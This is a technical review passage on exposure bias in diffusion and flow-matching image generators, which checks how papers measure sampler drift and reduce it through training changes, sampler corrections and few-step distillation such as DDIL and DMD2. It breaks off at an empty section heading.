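They also tested what makes predictions longer. The network receives the step number along with the image, and in training this number always matches the amount of noise. Yu and colleagues fixed the step number and varied the noise in real images. Images with too much noise for the step number led to longer predictions, and images with too little led to shorter ones. They concluded that the sampler's states have too low a signal-to-noise ratio for their step number. This ratio is

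SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

With the linear schedule it is 8.7 at step 100 and 0.085 at step 500.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Extra noise makes predictions longer, but other defects in a state, such as wrong shapes or colours, might do the same. Yu and colleagues call the mismatch more fundamental than exposure bias and a cause of it. But the mismatch exists only because the sampler takes its own output as input, so it is simpler to treat it as a form of exposure bias.

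If the states do carry too much noise, their error has the opposite sign to the 5% overstatement. In the Gaussian example, a network that understates the noise leaves too much behind. With a 5% understatement, predictions at the end of sampling are 5% longer than on true states for the stochastic sampler and 29% longer for the deterministic one. Excess noise might also explain why, with 1,000 steps, adding less fresh noise at each step than the theoretical optimum derived by Bao and colleagues gave a better FID, a puzzle that Ning and colleagues discuss.

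### Variance around the original image

Ning, Li and colleagues also tried to derive the drift mathematically. Their derivation starts from a true noisy image x_{t+1} and takes one sampling step. They assume that the network's estimate of the clean image is

x̃_0 = x_0 + e_{t+1} · ε_0

where e_{t+1} is the size of the error and ε_0 is Gaussian noise independent of everything else. Putting this into the stochastic sampler gives a state x̂_t with mean √ᾱ_t · x_0 and variance

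1 − ᾱ_t + (√ᾱ_t · β_{t+1} · e_{t+1} / (1 − ᾱ_{t+1}))²

In training, the variance around the same mean is 1 − ᾱ_t. They concluded that sampling always produces too much variance, that the excess accumulates over many steps, and that the root cause of exposure bias is the network's failure to recover x_0.

The Gaussian example contradicts this reading. Start from a true x_{t+1}, take one step with the exact noise estimate, and look at the result for a fixed x_0. Its mean and variance are

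mean = (1 − β_{t+1}) · √ᾱ_t · x_0

variance = 1 − (1 − β_{t+1})² · ᾱ_t

The variance is larger than 1 − ᾱ_t, so an exact model also has a variance gap. The states have not drifted, though, because their variance over all values of x_0 is (1 − β_{t+1})² · ᾱ_t + 1 − (1 − β_{t+1})² · ᾱ_t = 1, the same as in training.

The gap appears because the calculation follows one original image. A noisy photograph of a dog could have come from many slightly different photographs of dogs. An exact sampler draws one of them at random, with the right probabilities, and rarely draws the original. Training doesn't require the sampler to recover the original, and no sampler could always do so from heavy noise, because the noisy image doesn't contain enough information to identify it.

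From these variances, Ning and colleagues built a measure of exposure bias:

δ_t = (√β′_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t))²

β′_t is the variance of the sampler's states after a run that starts at step T, once the mean √ᾱ_t · x_0 has been subtracted. For this measure the problem is more severe, because after 1,000 steps of noise almost nothing connects the state to x_0. In the example, an exact sampler's states are then independent of x_0 and their variance around √ᾱ_t · x_0 is 1 + ᾱ_t:

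| Step t | Training states | Exact model, one step from a true state | Exact model, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0025 | 2.00 |

Calculated this way, δ_t for the exact model is 1.1 at step 100 and nearly 2 at the end. Ning and colleagues measured variance errors on CIFAR-10 that grew towards the end of a 20-step run, and an exact model would show the same kind of growth. They also report that δ_t correlates strongly with FID for a given trained model. δ_t may therefore be useful for comparing sampler settings, but a value above zero doesn't show that a model has drifted.

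Yu and colleagues corrected one of the assumptions. An estimate of the form x_0 plus independent noise would on average be longer than a real image, whereas an average over possible images has to be shorter. They measured the estimates on CIFAR-10 and found them shorter than real images, both for noised real images and during sampling. They therefore assume

x̃_0 = γ_t · x_0 + φ_t · ε, with γ_t at most 1

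and derive that a sampled state always has a lower signal-to-noise ratio than a true one at the same step. The exact model in the example has estimates of this form, with γ_t = ᾱ_t. One step from a true state, its ratio at step 100 is 8.4 instead of 8.7, although its states have exactly the distribution seen in training. So the lower ratio in their theorem follows from averaging over possible images, with or without drift. Their evidence for a real excess of noise is the comparison of prediction lengths.

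A similar difficulty affects a newer measure for flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network predicts a velocity along straight lines between noise and data. *ReflexFlow* (2025) defines exposure bias at a single step as the change in the predicted velocity v when the sampler's state replaces the true one:

v(x̂_t, t) − v(x_t, t)

*Exposure Bias Can Alleviate Itself via Directional and Frequency Rectification* (2026) uses the same idea and simulates one sampling step during training to obtain x̂_t. The measure takes little compute and describes how strongly the network reacts to a changed input. But it is usually above zero even for an exact network, because the true state lies on the line to one particular image, while the network moves towards an average of many, so the simulated state differs from the true one.

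Researchers can measure drift by comparing a set of sampled states with a set of noised real images at the same step. If the model is exact, the two sets should have the same variance and the same average prediction length, and the kernel distance between them should be near zero. Researchers can vary the number of steps to see how much of any remaining difference is step-size error.

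## Ways to reduce drift in diffusion models

Some remedies for drift change how the network trains, which takes a new or continued training run. Others change only the sampler. Most add little computation, and most lower FID, sometimes by more than half. It is harder to tell whether they do this by keeping the sampler's states closer to the ones seen in training.

### Noise on the input but not on the target

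The simplest training remedy gives the network slightly wrong inputs to practise on. In *Input Perturbation Reduces Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, Ning and colleagues draw a second noise vector ξ for each training image and feed the network

y_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (ε + γξ)

with γ = 0.1. The loss is still ‖ε − ε_θ(y_t, t)‖², so the network has to report ε alone although its input also contains γξ. It can't separate the two, so it has to give similar answers for nearby inputs, and a small error in the sampler's state should then change its prediction less. Sampling stays the same.

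To choose γ, Ning and colleagues measured the errors in a trained model's estimates of the clean image. The errors were close to Gaussian, with an average standard deviation of about 0.2. They tried values of γ between 0 and 0.2 and used 0.1 for every dataset.

A control experiment tested whether the extra noise helps by itself. The control network received inputs with exactly the same distribution as y_t, but its target was all the noise in the input, rescaled to variance 1. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10:

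| Input | Target | 80 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_t | ε | 3.63 | 3.37 | 2.95 | 2.99 |
| y_t | All the noise in y_t | 4.24 | 3.90 | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| y_t | ε only | 2.93 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

The control did worse than ordinary training, so the mismatch between input and target matters. Given the total noise ε + γξ, the best estimate of ε is the total divided by 1 + γ², while the control's target is the total divided by √(1 + γ²). The best possible network under input perturbation therefore outputs the control's predictions divided by √(1 + γ²), which is about 1.005. If both networks had reached their optimum, this half-percent difference in scale would account for the whole gap between the last two rows.

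Real networks don't reach their optimum, so making them less sensitive to their input may also help. Ning and colleagues tried two standard ways of doing this. At 1,000 steps, penalizing the size of the network's gradients lowered FID to 2.80, and penalizing large weights lowered it to 2.82. The gradient penalty needs an extra backward pass per training step and was too slow for larger datasets.

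Input perturbation does not make training steps slower, and networks trained with it converged sooner. On FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, training with perturbation took 180,000 iterations instead of 420,000, and the FID at 1,000 sampling steps was 2.98 instead of 9.65. The gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller.

Input perturbation has given conflicting results with very few sampling steps. Ning and colleagues found that it improved FID on CIFAR-10 from 14.21 to 10.54 in a deterministic 10-step run. *Alleviating Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models through Sampling with Shifted Time Steps* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the same kind of sampler with the larger ADM network. There, input perturbation worsened FID from 12.11 to 20.95 at 10 steps and from 28.98 to 50.58 at 5, but improved it from 4.45 to 2.86 at 50. The different networks may explain the conflict, but input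 perturbation isn't guaranteed to help short runs.

### Training on states the sampler reaches

Gaussian noise is only a rough imitation of the sampler's errors. Li and van der Schaar instead add a penalty to the ordinary loss, meant as an upper bound on the cumulative error:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + weight × (estimated distance between sampled and true states)

Estimating that distance requires sampled states, so training has to run part of the sampler. The kernel distance isn't such a bound, but it can still be a useful penalty because it is zero when the two sets of states have the same distribution.

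Multi-step scheduled sampling trains the network on states that it has produced itself over several denoising steps. It is the image counterpart of the scheduled sampling used for text. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* reports that it lowered the FID of an improved DDPM on CIFAR-10 from 7.81 to 5.25 with 30 sampling steps and from 3.72 to 3.49 with 100.

Training a diffusion model to correct drift requires a new target for each drifted state, because the target computed from the original noise ε leaves the drift in place. Suppose a pixel has clean value 0.5 and noise value −1, and a flow-matching model mixes 60% of the clean value with 40% of the noise. The true state is −0.1, and the target velocity, noise minus clean value, is −1.5. If the sampler has drifted to −0.14, following this velocity back to zero noise gives −0.14 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.46, which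 is still off by the full drift of 0.04. The velocity that leads back to 0.5 is (−0.14 − 0.5)/0.4 = −1.6.

The general rule is to ask which prediction would lead from the drifted state to the original image:

flow matching: v = (x̂ − x_0)/σ, where σ is the share of noise in the state

noise prediction: ε = (x̂_t − √ᾱ_t · x_0)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)

Both formulas give the ordinary target if the state hasn't drifted.

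Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, use this rule to fine-tune a text-to-image model after its main training. With z_0 for the image in compressed form and z_1 for the noise, one training step works as follows:

1. Mix image and noise: z = (1 − σ) · z_0 + σ · z_1. Compute the ordinary loss there, with target z_1 − z_0.
2. Let the model take one sampling step from z, without passing weight updates back through it. This step uses guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the effect of the text prompt.
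3. Mix the resulting state with the same noise z_1 again, up to a randomly chosen noise level σ′. Call the result z′.
4. Compute a second loss at z′, with target (z′ − z_0)/σ′.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce a weighted sum of both losses.

Reusing the same noise keeps z′ near the straight line between z_0 and z_1, where z_0 is still a sensible image to move towards. With fresh noise, or after many sampling steps, the state might be closer to a different image, and the target would train the model to move towards the wrong one.

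The target is slightly off even after one step. The model computes the new state from z, so that state can't contain more information about z_0 than z did, whereas a real image mixed with less noise does. Training on these computed states therefore teaches slightly vaguer estimates than the sampler needs. For example, if the data are single numbers with variance 1 and the model is exact, the best estimate of the clean number under this target is about 4% too small after one of 50 sampling steps from the halfway point, before any re-noising. Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling applies here in a milder form, because the rollout lasts only one step and the ordinary loss counteracts the effect.

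Qin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 10,000 iterations on 286,119 captioned images. The score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours, rose from 0.63 to 0.70 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.78 with their method, SOAR. Accuracy at rendering written text rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.67 with SOAR. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but each SOAR iteration needs extra network passes for the sampling step and the second loss, so some of the gain may come from more computation.

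Reinforcement learning can push a single score higher. Qin and colleagues cite Flow-GRPO, which trains on a reward and raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, but they warn that training hard on one reward can reduce diversity and harm other qualities. Their own method needs no reward model. They attribute malformed hands, wrong object counts and broken lettering to exposure bias. Their method's gains are consistent with that explanation, but the scores measure finished images, not the distance between sampled and true states.

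*ReflexFlow* applies a similar principle to flow matching under the name Anti-Drift Rectification. It simulates sampling during training, feeds the network the drifted state and adjusts the target to suit that state. This method has the same weakness, since the adjusted target still comes from one particular image.

### Dividing the predicted noise by a constant

Retraining is expensive, so most later work changes only the sampler. In *Elucidating the Exposure Bias in Diffusion Models*, Ning and colleagues start from their finding that a network's noise predictions are longer during sampling than on real noisy images. Their remedy, epsilon scaling, divides each prediction by a number λ_t slightly above 1:

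x̂_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x̂_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x̂_t, t)/λ_t] + σ_t · z

In principle, one could calculate λ_t from how much longer the predictions are at each step. On CIFAR-10, this gives a straight line, λ_t = kt + b. Ning and colleagues found it easier to search for the best values directly. They generated 10,000 images per setting, computed the FID and refined the value in smaller and smaller increments. This took 6 to 10 trials for a constant λ.

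In 2024, when the paper appeared, these were among the best results for stochastic samplers. The table shows the FID of the ADM model, with a constant λ for 100 and 50 steps and a linear one for 20:

| Steps | CIFAR-10 | With scaling | Faces (FFHQ) | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 14.52 | 6.77 |
| 50 | 4.43 | 2.49 | 26.15 | 9.50 |
| 20 | 10.36 | 4.31 | 59.35 | 24.83 |

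With a constant λ, the two scores at 20 steps would be 5.15 and 26.14. The best constant for CIFAR-10 was 1.017, which changed the predicted noise by less than 2% but cut FID by a third to a half. At 100 steps, any λ between 1.015 and 1.019 gave an FID between 2.17 and 2.31, so the exact value isn't critical. Scaling adds no network calls.

Scaling helps deterministic samplers less than stochastic ones, and it helps the more accurate deterministic samplers least. At 100 steps, it lowered FID from 4.06 to 3.38 for DDIM and from 6.73 to 4.01 for DDIM's stochastic counterpart. On the EDM model with 35 network calls, it lowered FID from 3.81 to 2.80 for Euler's method but only from 1.97 to 1.95 for Heun's second-order method. Heun's method already removes most of the step-size error, which leaves little for scaling to correct.

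### Changing the step number

If the sampler's state no longer has the amount of noise that its step number implies, one can change the number instead of the state. The Time-Shift Sampler by Li and colleagues does this after every step:

1. Compute the variance of the pixel values in the new state.
2. Among the step numbers in a window around the current one, find the one whose noise variance 1 − ᾱ is closest to it.
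3. Give the network that number at the next step.

Below a cutoff, somewhere between steps 200 and 400, the sampler goes back to the ordinary numbers.

On CIFAR-10 with 10 steps, the method lowered the FID of DDIM from 18.71 to 12.21 and that of a fourth-order solver from 6.99 to 3.88. With 5 steps it hardly helped the fourth-order solver, whose FID went from 31.30 to 31.11. The variance calculation made one second-order sampler about 10% slower on a small network and added negligible time on a larger one.

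The variance of a state is an imperfect measure of its noise, because the image also contributes to the variance. For example, adding exactly the noise of step 300 to an image with pixel variance 0.5 gives a total variance of about 0.80. That is the noise variance of step 400, so the method would detect a mismatch where none exists. A narrow window limits such errors. The cutoff does too, because the image contributes most at low noise.

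### Changing the state by frequency

A diffusion sampler forms the large shapes of an image early and the fine detail late. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* therefore measures the two separately. It uses the Haar wavelet transform, which splits an image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and stores one sum and three differences per block. The sums represent the large shapes, and the differences the detail.

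The measurement runs the deterministic sampler from real images with added noise and compares the average squared size, or energy, of the sampled states with that of real images noised to the same level. The sampled states had too little energy in the coarse part throughout the run, but too little in the detail only near the end.

The proposed fix, W++, multiplies each part by a weight above 1 after every step and then reassembles the image. The coarse part gets its extra weight mainly early in the run, for example through

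weight = 1 + w · σ_t

where σ_t is the size of the fresh noise, which shrinks as sampling proceeds. The detail gets its weight only near the end, since at high noise the differences between pixels are mostly noise and a larger weight would amplify it.

With ADM on CIFAR-10 at 20 steps, this method lowered FID from 10.36 to 4.56, compared with 5.15 for epsilon scaling with a constant λ. In a separate test, correcting only the coarse part lowered FID from 10.55 to 7.49, correcting only the detail lowered it to 7.58, and correcting both lowered it to 4.62. Sampling took 0.4% longer. On AMED, a newer sampler designed for very few network calls, the method lowered FID from 7.59 to 7.01 with 5 calls, while epsilon scaling lowered it to 7.53.

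In April 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no fixed weights for the state itself. At every step, they move the new state away from the sampler's estimate x̃_0 of the clean image:

x̂_{t−1} ← x̂_{t−1} + w_t · (x̂_{t−1} − x̃_0)

They apply this to the coarse and fine parts separately, again with weights that follow σ_t. On CIFAR-10 with 20 steps, FID fell from 13.19 to 7.57 for an improved DDPM, and on 256×256-pixel bedroom photographs it fell from 18.69 to 11.03. For the newer text-to-image model FLUX, they compare sample pictures made in 10 steps, which look less smooth and less overexposed with the correction. These pictures are weaker evidence than the scores, because a reader can't tell how typical they are.

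Adding the new correction to older ones lowers FID only slightly. On EDM with Euler's method and 35 calls, FID fell from 2.59 to 2.50 when the correction was added to epsilon scaling, and from 2.13 to 2.12 when it was added to W++. The three methods therefore seem to correct mostly the same error.

A manifold constraint reduces drift by keeping the sampler's estimates near the region, or manifold, where real images at the current noise level lie. Anti-bias prompts leave the main network's weights unchanged and train a small additional model, which supplies an extra input at each step to offset the expected drift. This requires some training, but much less than a new diffusion model.

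### Why removing less noise can help

Dividing the prediction by λ makes the sampler remove less noise. This fits poorly with the claim that sampled states are already too noisy, because scaling would then make them worse. In the Gaussian example of the previous section, with 1,000 steps and λ = 1.017, scaling raises the final variance from 1 to 1.03 with the stochastic sampler and to 1.18 with the deterministic one.

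Ning and colleagues report that scaling down the network's predictions brings their length during sampling closer to that of predictions on real noisy images. They say the smaller predictions push the state back towards the region where the network is reliable, but don't explain why removing less noise should produce cleaner states.

The correction by Yu and colleagues has the same problem. Subtracting part of a cleaner image from a noisier one makes the noisier one even noisier, so their update lowers the signal-to-noise ratio when the weights are positive. But according to their theory, this ratio is already too low. They describe the update as a push towards the true noisy state, a description that would fit a state with too little noise.

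The energy measurements in *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* come closest to explaining why these corrections work. If sampled states have too little energy, then leaving more noise in, multiplying the state by a weight above 1, and moving it away from the clean estimate all help correct the shortfall. The measurements compare averages over sets of images, so an exact network with small steps would show no gap. They don't fully settle the matter, because in the Gaussian example a state with less energy also gives a shorter noise prediction, but the measured predictions are longer. In real images, a state can have too little energy and still give a longer prediction, because near the end of sampling most of the state's energy comes from the picture, whereas the length of the prediction depends on what the network treats as noise.

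Long steps are one cause of missing energy. With exact noise estimates, the deterministic sampler in the Gaussian example ends with variance 0.83 after 20 steps. Bringing it back to 1 requires dividing the predictions by about 1.015 with 20 steps, 1.007 with 50 and 1.0035 with 100. Ning and colleagues searched for these divisors for DDIM on CIFAR-10 and found 1.0052, 1.0030 and 1.0014. Their values are two to three times closer to 1, but they are also above 1 and shrink in a similar way as the steps get shorter. Stochastic samplers can lose energy too. With the smaller of the two standard amounts of fresh noise, which Ning and colleagues use in their formulas, the variance after 20 steps is 0.71.

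Epsilon scaling would improve samples even from a perfect network when the sampler takes long steps, because it offsets step-size error. At 1,000 steps, where that error is tiny, scaling still lowered ADM's FID on CIFAR-10 from 3.01 to 2.21, so it must also compensate for some error in the network. Input perturbation may work in part the same way, because in the Gaussian example it trains the network to predict noise up to 1% smaller than the exact estimate.

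The best λ isn't always above 1. For DiT, a diffusion model built on a transformer, the best values were 0.965, 0.989 and 0.995 with 20, 50 and 100 steps, and FID at 20 steps fell from 12.95 to 10.00. For EDM with Heun's method and 21 network calls, the best value was 0.9985. Since the direction of the best correction varies, the intermediate samples can't always have too much noise or always too little.

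### Less drift or better-tuned samplers

FID alone can't show whether a sampler stays closer to the training states or just has settings that suit the score. Ning and colleagues chose λ by its effect on FID. Li and colleagues' window and cutoff, and the weights in the two wavelet methods, are also adjustable settings that the baselines don't have. A fair comparison would include a similar search over the baselines' own settings.

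The Time-Shift results show how much this can matter. DDIM can space its steps evenly or place more of them at low noise, where the picture takes its final form. The table gives FID on CIFAR-10 from Li and colleagues' own experiments:

| Steps | Even spacing | Even spacing with time shift | More steps at low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.71 | 12.21 | 13.70 |
| 20 | 11.05 | 8.03 | 6.91 |
| 50 | 7.09 | 5.56 | 4.71 |
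| 100 | 5.66 | 4.56 | 4.23 |

With 20 or more sampling steps, changing the spacing of the steps helped more than time shift did, and respacing doesn't rely on a theory of exposure bias. Adding time shift to the better-spaced sampler still improved its score from 6.91 to 6.12 at 20 steps, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

The choice of solver matters even more. The next table combines results for one EDM network on CIFAR-10, with the class of each picture given to the network:

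| Network calls | Euler | Euler, epsilon scaling | Euler, W++ | Euler, Yu and colleagues | Heun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10.66 | 6.59 | 4.68 | 5.67 | 6.69 |
| 21 | 5.91 | 3.74 | 2.84 | 3.37 | 2.17 |
| 35 | 3.74 | 2.59 | 2.13 | 2.41 | 1.82 |

With 21 or 35 network calls, Heun's method without any correction beats Euler's method with any of the corrections. The corrected versions of Euler's method win only at 13 calls, where Heun's method takes only a few long steps. Most of the corrections' gain on this network therefore probably comes from removing error that a better solver would have avoided.

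The best evidence of reduced drift comes from input perturbation. Ning and colleagues repeated their test of adding noise to a real image and then denoising it. After 100 steps, ordinary ADM and the perturbed model had almost the same FID, 0.983 and 0.972. After 1,000 steps, ADM scored 3.544 and the perturbed model 2.742. The gap widened with the length of the run, as expected if the perturbed model accumulated less error. But a network that is more accurate at high noise levels would produce the same pattern, because only the longer runs include those levels.

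The evidence that epsilon scaling reduces drift is less convincing. Ning and colleagues report that it lowers δ_t, their measure of exposure bias, at the end of sampling, but an exact model also has a large δ_t, so a lower value need not mean less drift. The closer match in prediction length is better evidence, but it concerns only length, and they point out that scaling can't correct an error in a prediction's direction.

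A more direct test would compare sampled states with real noisy images before and after the correction, with the same solver and enough steps to make step-size error negligible. Until such results exist for a given model, anyone using a deterministic sampler with 20 or more network calls should try a second-order solver and better step spacing before searching for λ. That search requires generating about 60,000 to 100,000 images, at 10,000 per trial.

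## Diffusion students that sample in a few steps

The sampler corrections in the previous section help little when a model has only a few network calls to make an image. To sample in four calls or fewer, engineers usually distil the diffusion model into a student that takes much longer steps. A one-step student has no exposure bias because its only input is pure noise, both in training and in use. A student that takes two or more steps has to continue from states it produced itself, so it can have exposure bias.

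### Why fewer steps can make drift worse

Garrepalli, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *DDIL*, argue that a diffusion model with many steps can correct itself because the sets of noisy images at neighbouring noise levels overlap. A state that is slightly too noisy still looks like an ordinary state from a step or two earlier, so the network's next prediction is sound and sampling moves back towards probable images. When neighbouring levels are far apart, the same kind of error can produce a state that falls between them, unlike those the student was trained on.

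In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the total length of the added noise varies by about 1.3% from one random draw to the next. Under the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise weight is 0.960 at step 500 and differs by 0.04% at step 499, too small a difference to detect from the noise. A four-step student goes straight from step 500 to step 250, where the weight is 0.691. If it arrives with a weight of 0.75, the state is 9% too noisy for step 250 and far too clean for step 500.

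Garrepalli and colleagues don't measure the overlap directly. Sampling in four steps also leaves fewer chances for error than sampling in a thousand. But each of the four steps is harder to learn, and a student that makes a mistake on the first has only three left to correct it.

### What the student sees in training

Progressive distillation, the 2022 method by Salimans and Ho, halves the number of steps in each round. Write a_t for the weight of the image at step t and b_t for the weight of the noise (√ᾱ_t and √(1 − ᾱ_t) in the earlier notation). One training step works as follows:

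1. Add noise to a real image to get a state z_t.
2. Let the teacher take two deterministic steps, which lead to a state z_s.
3. Work out which estimate of the clean image would carry the student from z_t to z_s in a single step.
4. Adjust the student so that its own estimate comes closer to that target.

The target in step 3 is

x* = (z_s − (b_s/b_t) · z_t) / (a_s − (b_s/b_t) · a_t)

which is the DDIM update solved for the clean image. When a round ends, the student becomes the teacher of the next. Garrepalli and colleagues started from 32 steps and went down to 16, 8, 4 and 2.

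Consistency distillation uses the fact that every state on a deterministic trajectory leads to the same finished image. The student f should therefore give the same answer from two neighbouring states:

loss = distance(f(z_t, t), f(z_s, s)), with no updates through the second term

z_t is again a noised real image, and the teacher takes one short step from it to reach z_s. In the usual procedure for sampling in several steps, the student estimates the finished image, fresh noise is added to bring that estimate to the next noise level, and the process repeats.

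Both methods are teacher-forced forms of trajectory matching. *Learning Few-Step Diffusion Models by Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective of trajectory distillation as a KL divergence between two joint distributions over pairs of states. In both distributions, the starting states come from noised real images, so the loss doesn't depend on how the student behaves in states it reaches by itself.

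Distribution matching distillation, or DMD, which Yin and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets no target for individual images. Li, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?*, write its loss for a one-step student G as

loss = ∫ w(t) · KL(student's images with noise t ‖ teacher's images with noise t) dt

gradient = E[w(t) · (s_student(x_t, t) − s_teacher(x_t, t)) · ∂G(z)/∂θ]

where z is the starting noise, x_t is the student's image with noise added, and w(t) is a weight. The teacher supplies the score s_teacher. A second diffusion network, which trains continually on the student's images, supplies s_student. The difference between the two scores points towards images that are more probable for the teacher and less typical of the student. This is KL with the student first, the usual direction in on-policy distillation of language models, so it penalises improbable images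 much more than missing ones.

The teacher has to judge images it would not have made, and early in training these may be poor. In *Distribution Backtracking Builds a Faster Convergence Trajectory for Diffusion Distillation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out that the teacher's scores are unreliable on such images. They first train a copy of the teacher on images from the untrained student, usually for about 200 iterations, and save it at intervals. They then use the saved copies in reverse order as a series of easier teachers. On 64 by 64 pixel face photographs, their one-step student reached an FID of 10.88, compared with 19.93 for Diff-Instruct, an earlier method based on the same scores. The "trajectory" in the title is the path of training, not a sampling run.

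A student that samples in several steps also needs intermediate states to train on. DMD2, the 2024 successor to DMD, gets them by backward simulation, which runs the student's own sampler from pure noise to a randomly chosen step.

| Method | What the student has to match | States it sees in training |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive distillation | Where two teacher steps lead | Noised real images |
| Consistency distillation | Its own answer at a slightly less noisy state | Noised real images, and points one teacher step further on |
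| DMD with one step | The teacher's distribution of images | Pure noise |
| DMD2 with several steps | The teacher's distribution of images | States from the student's own runs |

### DDIL

Garrepalli and colleagues treat denoising as a decision process, much as Arora and colleagues did for text. The state is a noisy image together with its step number, the action is the next, less noisy image, and that image becomes the next state. Progressive distillation is then behaviour cloning with a horizon of only a few steps. Their method, DDIL, adapts DAgger and draws training states from three sources: real images with noise added, runs of the teacher and runs of the student. With progressive distillation it works like this:

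1. Start a run from pure noise. At each step, choose at random whether the student takes one long step or the teacher takes two short ones.
2. Store the states along the way in a replay buffer, which is a stock of past states for training.
3. For each training example, either take a state from the buffer or add noise to a real image.
4. Let the teacher take two steps from that state, compute x* and adjust the student.
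5. From time to time, replace the oldest states in the buffer with new ones.

DDIM needs only the current state, so either model can take over at any step of a mixed run. The buffer added less than 5% to the training time.

DDIL leaves the loss of each distillation method alone and changes only its inputs. With latent consistency models (LCM), which apply consistency distillation to compressed images, the student runs alone to a random step, because a teacher without consistency training can't share a run with it. With DMD2, either the student or the teacher runs from noise to a chosen step, and the student continues from there. The shares of the three sources differ accordingly:

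| Method | Noised real images | Teacher's runs | Student's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive, first 6,000 updates of a round | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| Progressive, next 4,000 updates | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| LCM | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| DMD2 | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The progressive figures are for the round from 16 steps to 8. The student's share rises during training, as it can in DAgger.

Unlike DAgger, DDIL discards old states, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over. The teacher's answer is also a weaker correction than a driver's steering back to the middle of the road. A deterministic sampler can preserve most of an earlier error, as it did in the Gaussian example, so the teacher's two steps from a stray state may end at another stray state. The student learns to continue accurately from its current state, which prevents new errors but may not undo old ones.

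The paper gives DAgger's error as O(Tε) and teacher-forced methods' error as O(Tε²), but the bound it borrows for the latter is O(T²ε). The printed version would make teacher forcing look better than DAgger, since ε² is smaller than ε for any error rate below 1. With the correct exponents and T = 4, the teacher-forced bound is only four times DAgger's, so the bounds alone are a weak argument for on-policy training of such short runs.

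The table shows the results with and without DDIL. FID compares 30,000 generated images with real photographs for the same set of captions. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image close by, so it falls when the student fails to generate some kinds of images.

| Student | Steps | FID without | FID with | Coverage without | Coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 4 | 14.72 | 13.97 | 0.397 | 0.411 |
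| Progressive | 2 | 16.46 | 15.81 | 0.202 | 0.249 |
| LCM | 4 | 16.45 | 15.87 | 0.481 | 0.493 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 23.24 | 18.73 | 0.196 | 0.234 |

The teacher was the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, except for DMD2, which used the larger SSD-1B. For progressive distillation and LCM, FID improved consistently, but only by about 4 to 5%.

Garrepalli and colleagues also use thresholding, which clips a network's estimate to the range of values that real data can take. For LCM, thresholding alone left FID almost unchanged (16.45 to 16.44), but adding it to DDIL lowered FID further, from 15.87 to 15.34. They trained DMD2 with only 7 images per batch and report that quality deteriorated during training unless they used thresholding.

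### A test for drift in short runs

To check that students drift at all, Garrepalli and colleagues ran a four-step student and a 32-step teacher together, choosing the teacher for each quarter of the run with probability p. If the student never left the teacher's trajectory, they reasoned, p shouldn't matter. CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its caption, and higher is better:

| Probability of choosing the teacher | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
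|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 22.42 | 21.92 | 21.95 | 22.33 | 23.14 |
| CLIP score | 0.302 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.319 |

The paper describes this as a consistent improvement in both scores, but only the CLIP score improves throughout. FID is best with a little help from the teacher and worst with the most help. The test also doesn't isolate covariate shift, because the teacher takes eight short steps where the student takes one long step, so it may do better from any state, including one without drift. According to the main text, the student came from ordinary progressive distillation, but according to the appendix, it was trained with DDIL. The student's FID without the teacher, 22.42, matches that of the DDIL student in the main results, so any gap the test found probably remained after DDIL training.

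In a second experiment, the student began the run and the teacher finished it. When the student took only the first quarter, the CLIP score was 0.321, the same as the teacher's own. It fell to 0.314 when the teacher took over halfway and to 0.306 when it took over for the last quarter. In sample pictures of a horse, the teacher couldn't repair malformed legs if it took over halfway or later. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because the score with no teacher steps is the student's 0.302. But the experiment suggests that a teacher can repair the student's first step almost completely and later ones less well.

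### Own trajectories only, and the loss of diversity

DMD2 and Imagine Flash, another method from 2024, train only on the student's own runs. Garrepalli and colleagues accept that this deals with covariate shift but argue that it sacrifices diversity, because the later steps never train on kinds of picture that the student drops at the first step.

Their DMD2 results fit this. Coverage was 0.271 for the SSD-1B teacher, 0.196 for the DMD2 student and 0.234 for the DDIL student, which also trained on the teacher's runs. The DDIL student was therefore less diverse than its teacher by coverage, and also by recall (0.658 against 0.679), although they conclude that it was more diverse. They also trained with a batch of 7 images, while the original DMD2 used 128, so their baseline may be weaker than DMD2 at full scale.

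DDIL did not make the pictures for a given caption more varied. The average perceptual difference among ten pictures for the same caption stayed at 0.60 for four-step progressive distillation and 0.58 for two-step, and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for LCM.

The loss may matter as much as the states the student is trained on. KL(student || teacher) penalizes the student only lightly for missing parts of the teacher's distribution, whichever states the student starts from. Methods that train on the student's own path with a plain squared error make it possible to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the states.

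### Imitating the teacher's velocity

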